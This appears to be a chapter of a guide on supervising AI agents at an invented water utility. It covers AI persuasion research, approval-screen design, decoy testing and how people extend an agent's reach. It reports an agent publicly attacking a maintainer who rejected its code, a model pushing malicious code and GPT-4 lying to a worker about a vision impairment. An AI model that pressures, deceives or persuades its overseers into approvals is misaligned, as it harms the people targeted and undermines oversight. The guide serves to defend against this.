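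Supervising an agent by interrupting it may work well for code, where a programmer can usually restore the previous version. It works less well for a valve, because an operator may interrupt only after the water has drained. Before letting staff supervise this way, a utility should check that they could notice and stop each permitted action in time, or undo it afterwards.

The same research estimated that 73% of tool calls through Anthropic's public interface had a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people were less often involved where mistakes might be harder to spot. A model classified the calls from limited context, and the figures show only whether a person was involved, not what that person did. Official advice has the same weakness when it asks for a human in the loop without defining what the human must do.

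### Persuasion

When an agent writes its own approval requests, it is arguing for their approval. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a persuader and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

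AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to a debater's length and pace, AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its lead over debaters with extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

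This is a good reason to limit how much an agent can write on an approval form. But the agent would be persuasive even with a limit, since the restricted AI was still as convincing as a coached champion debater.

Another of the experiments measured what people did by letting them give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7. Among people whom the researchers contacted again after a median of 10 months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This drop is reassuring for elections but less so for approvals, because a supervisor has to stay convinced only until they approve the action.

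Covert persuasion had much less effect in a longer study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave people a chatbot that quietly argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) when the subject came up. After eight weeks, their views had moved by about 1 percentage point (0.034 standard deviations), with an uncertainty range that extended down to zero. A single openly persuasive conversation had about ten times the effect.

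Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong results in studies of AI persuasion haven't shown up outside them. He takes seriously the worry that an AI system might get people to act for it before it could act alone, but finds no evidence that persuasion on that scale is happening.

These findings are fairly consistent. Occasional hints have little effect, but a focused conversation about one decision can have a large effect, and an approval request is closer to that kind of conversation. However, most of the evidence concerns political opinions, and an engineer deciding about a familiar pump has better grounds for disagreeing with the agent. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0).

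### Pressure and paid work

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project wanted a human contributor for that task. The agent then published a blog post that named Shambaugh, accused him of prejudice against AI and speculated about his motives. It later posted an apology.

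Matplotlib didn't accept the code despite the pressure. It is unclear how much the agent's anonymous operator had shaped its behaviour. The refusal worked as it should, but the agent used a different permission, the ability to publish a web page, against the person who had refused. A maintainer with less support might have given in. A reviewer should therefore ask whether an agent can contact or write publicly about the people who approve its requests.

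Agents have also tried to persuade such people directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions an incident in the institute's testing that summer in which a model tried to get an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code.

Payment is a simpler way to get help. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes an OpenAI model that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The model was GPT-4, which was being tested before its release in 2023. It told a worker from the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, while a researcher operated the browser for it. The test therefore showed that the model could invent the lie, but not that it could have hired someone unaided.

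Some services now let agents hire people. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets agents search for people and book them for physical tasks through an MCP server. Many people signed up quickly, but sign-ups show only that people want work. Early reporters found few real jobs there, and some of those were publicity for AI companies. There is little evidence that agents regularly hire people this way.

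At the invented utility, the assistant wouldn't need such a service because *Create work order* already reaches contractors whom the utility pays by the job. These contractors lose money when they turn down work, so they have a reason not to question an order. If the assistant ever gets a tool that can make payments, a reviewer should treat that tool as possible write access to anything a hired stranger could change.

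### Designing the approval

The agent requests permitted changes through a form with fixed fields, and the same form can help the person who approves them. Suppose the assistant asks to speed up pump 4. The information on the supervisor's screen could come from several sources.

| What the supervisor sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Pump 4, from 60% to 65%, before 14:30 | The request itself |
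| The pump's present speed and the tank level, with times | A program that reads the plant's data without the assistant |
| Changes to this pump in the past hour, and the limit | The checking program |
| The expected flow and pressure | The rehearsal |
| The assistant's reason | The assistant, shown only after the supervisor has recorded a first decision |

The agent didn't write most of this evidence. Anthropic followed the same principle when it built auto mode. The model that judges each action sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic says this prevents the agent from talking the model into a bad decision. Adding the explanations and tool results made the model's judgements worse in testing.

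Withholding explanations can deprive reviewers of useful information. Anthropic's checker, for example, can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. A supervisor who never saw the assistant's reason might also reject a sensible change. Showing the reason only after the supervisor's first decision is a compromise, and logging how often supervisors then switch from "no" to "yes" would measure its influence.

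Independent evidence must also be free of an attacker's influence. If the screen showed a contractor's report in support of the request, a false statement in that report could mislead both the assistant and the supervisor. The screen should therefore show the source of each item, and a reading from a separate flow meter should count for more than an outside document.

Approval requests should be few enough for people to read. The checking program can reject anything outside the fixed limits and apply small, reversible changes without approval, so the supervisor sees only the unusual cases. For a longer job, the supervisor may review one whole plan more carefully than thirty separate steps, but the executor must then refuse any step that isn't in the plan. The utility would have to accept that some small mistakes will go through without a person seeing them.

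A request should lapse if nobody answers it. A supervisor should be able to refuse without writing a justification, and the assistant should not be able to send the same request to the supervisor's colleagues, since it could keep asking until it reached someone too busy to review it carefully.

A utility can test whether its approvals work by mixing in a few decoys, which are realistic requests that would be harmful if carried out but that the executor will never carry out. A supervisor who caught 13.6% of decoys, as Anthropic's testers did, would have about a 23% chance of missing all of a set of ten (0.864¹⁰). One who caught nine of the ten would almost certainly be reading more carefully than that. Staff should know that decoys exist, and managers shouldn't punish people for missing them, or supervisors may start refusing everything to be safe.

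For work orders, a phone call is the equivalent of an approval screen. Before closing a valve, the contractor could call the control room and read out the valve's number, and an operator could check it against the plant's current state. The contractor should use the phone number on a card the utility issued, because an order the assistant wrote could contain any phone number. The call takes a few minutes per job, so the utility might require it only for work that stops a pump or isolates a pipe.

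### Counting people in effective access

The graph that traces an agent's effective access already has a node for each person who acts on the agent's output. To judge how much these people reduce the risk, a reviewer needs to know what each person can change, what evidence they see besides what the agent gives them, and how often they refuse to act on the output.

Suppose a supervisor and a technician would each catch half of all harmful work orders if they reviewed them alone. If their judgments were independent, a quarter of the harmful orders would get past both. But if both rely on the assistant's description of the fault, they will tend to miss the same orders, and in the worst case half would get through. Adding a third reader of the same description would help little, but having someone check the equipment with a gauge might help a lot.

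A person's own permissions limit what an assistant can reach through them. An assistant that advises an apprentice can reach whatever the apprentice may touch. If it advises the engineer who holds the keys to the safety controllers, its effective access should include those controllers, even if the engineer has never followed a bad suggestion. The utility could send that engineer's questions to a separate assistant that doesn't read email or outside reports.

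Ordinary logs record the operator's name but not where the idea for a change came from. The invented utility could add one field to its operators' log to mark changes that began with the assistant's advice. A reviewer could then check a sample each month to see how many of the assistant's suggestions operators had altered or turned down.

If operators apply nearly all of the assistant's recommendations unchanged, the assistant is in practice controlling the pump through the operators' accounts. The utility should then apply the checks on size, rate and total change that it designed for the assistant's requests to these operator commands too, with the same exception for returning the pump to a safe speed.
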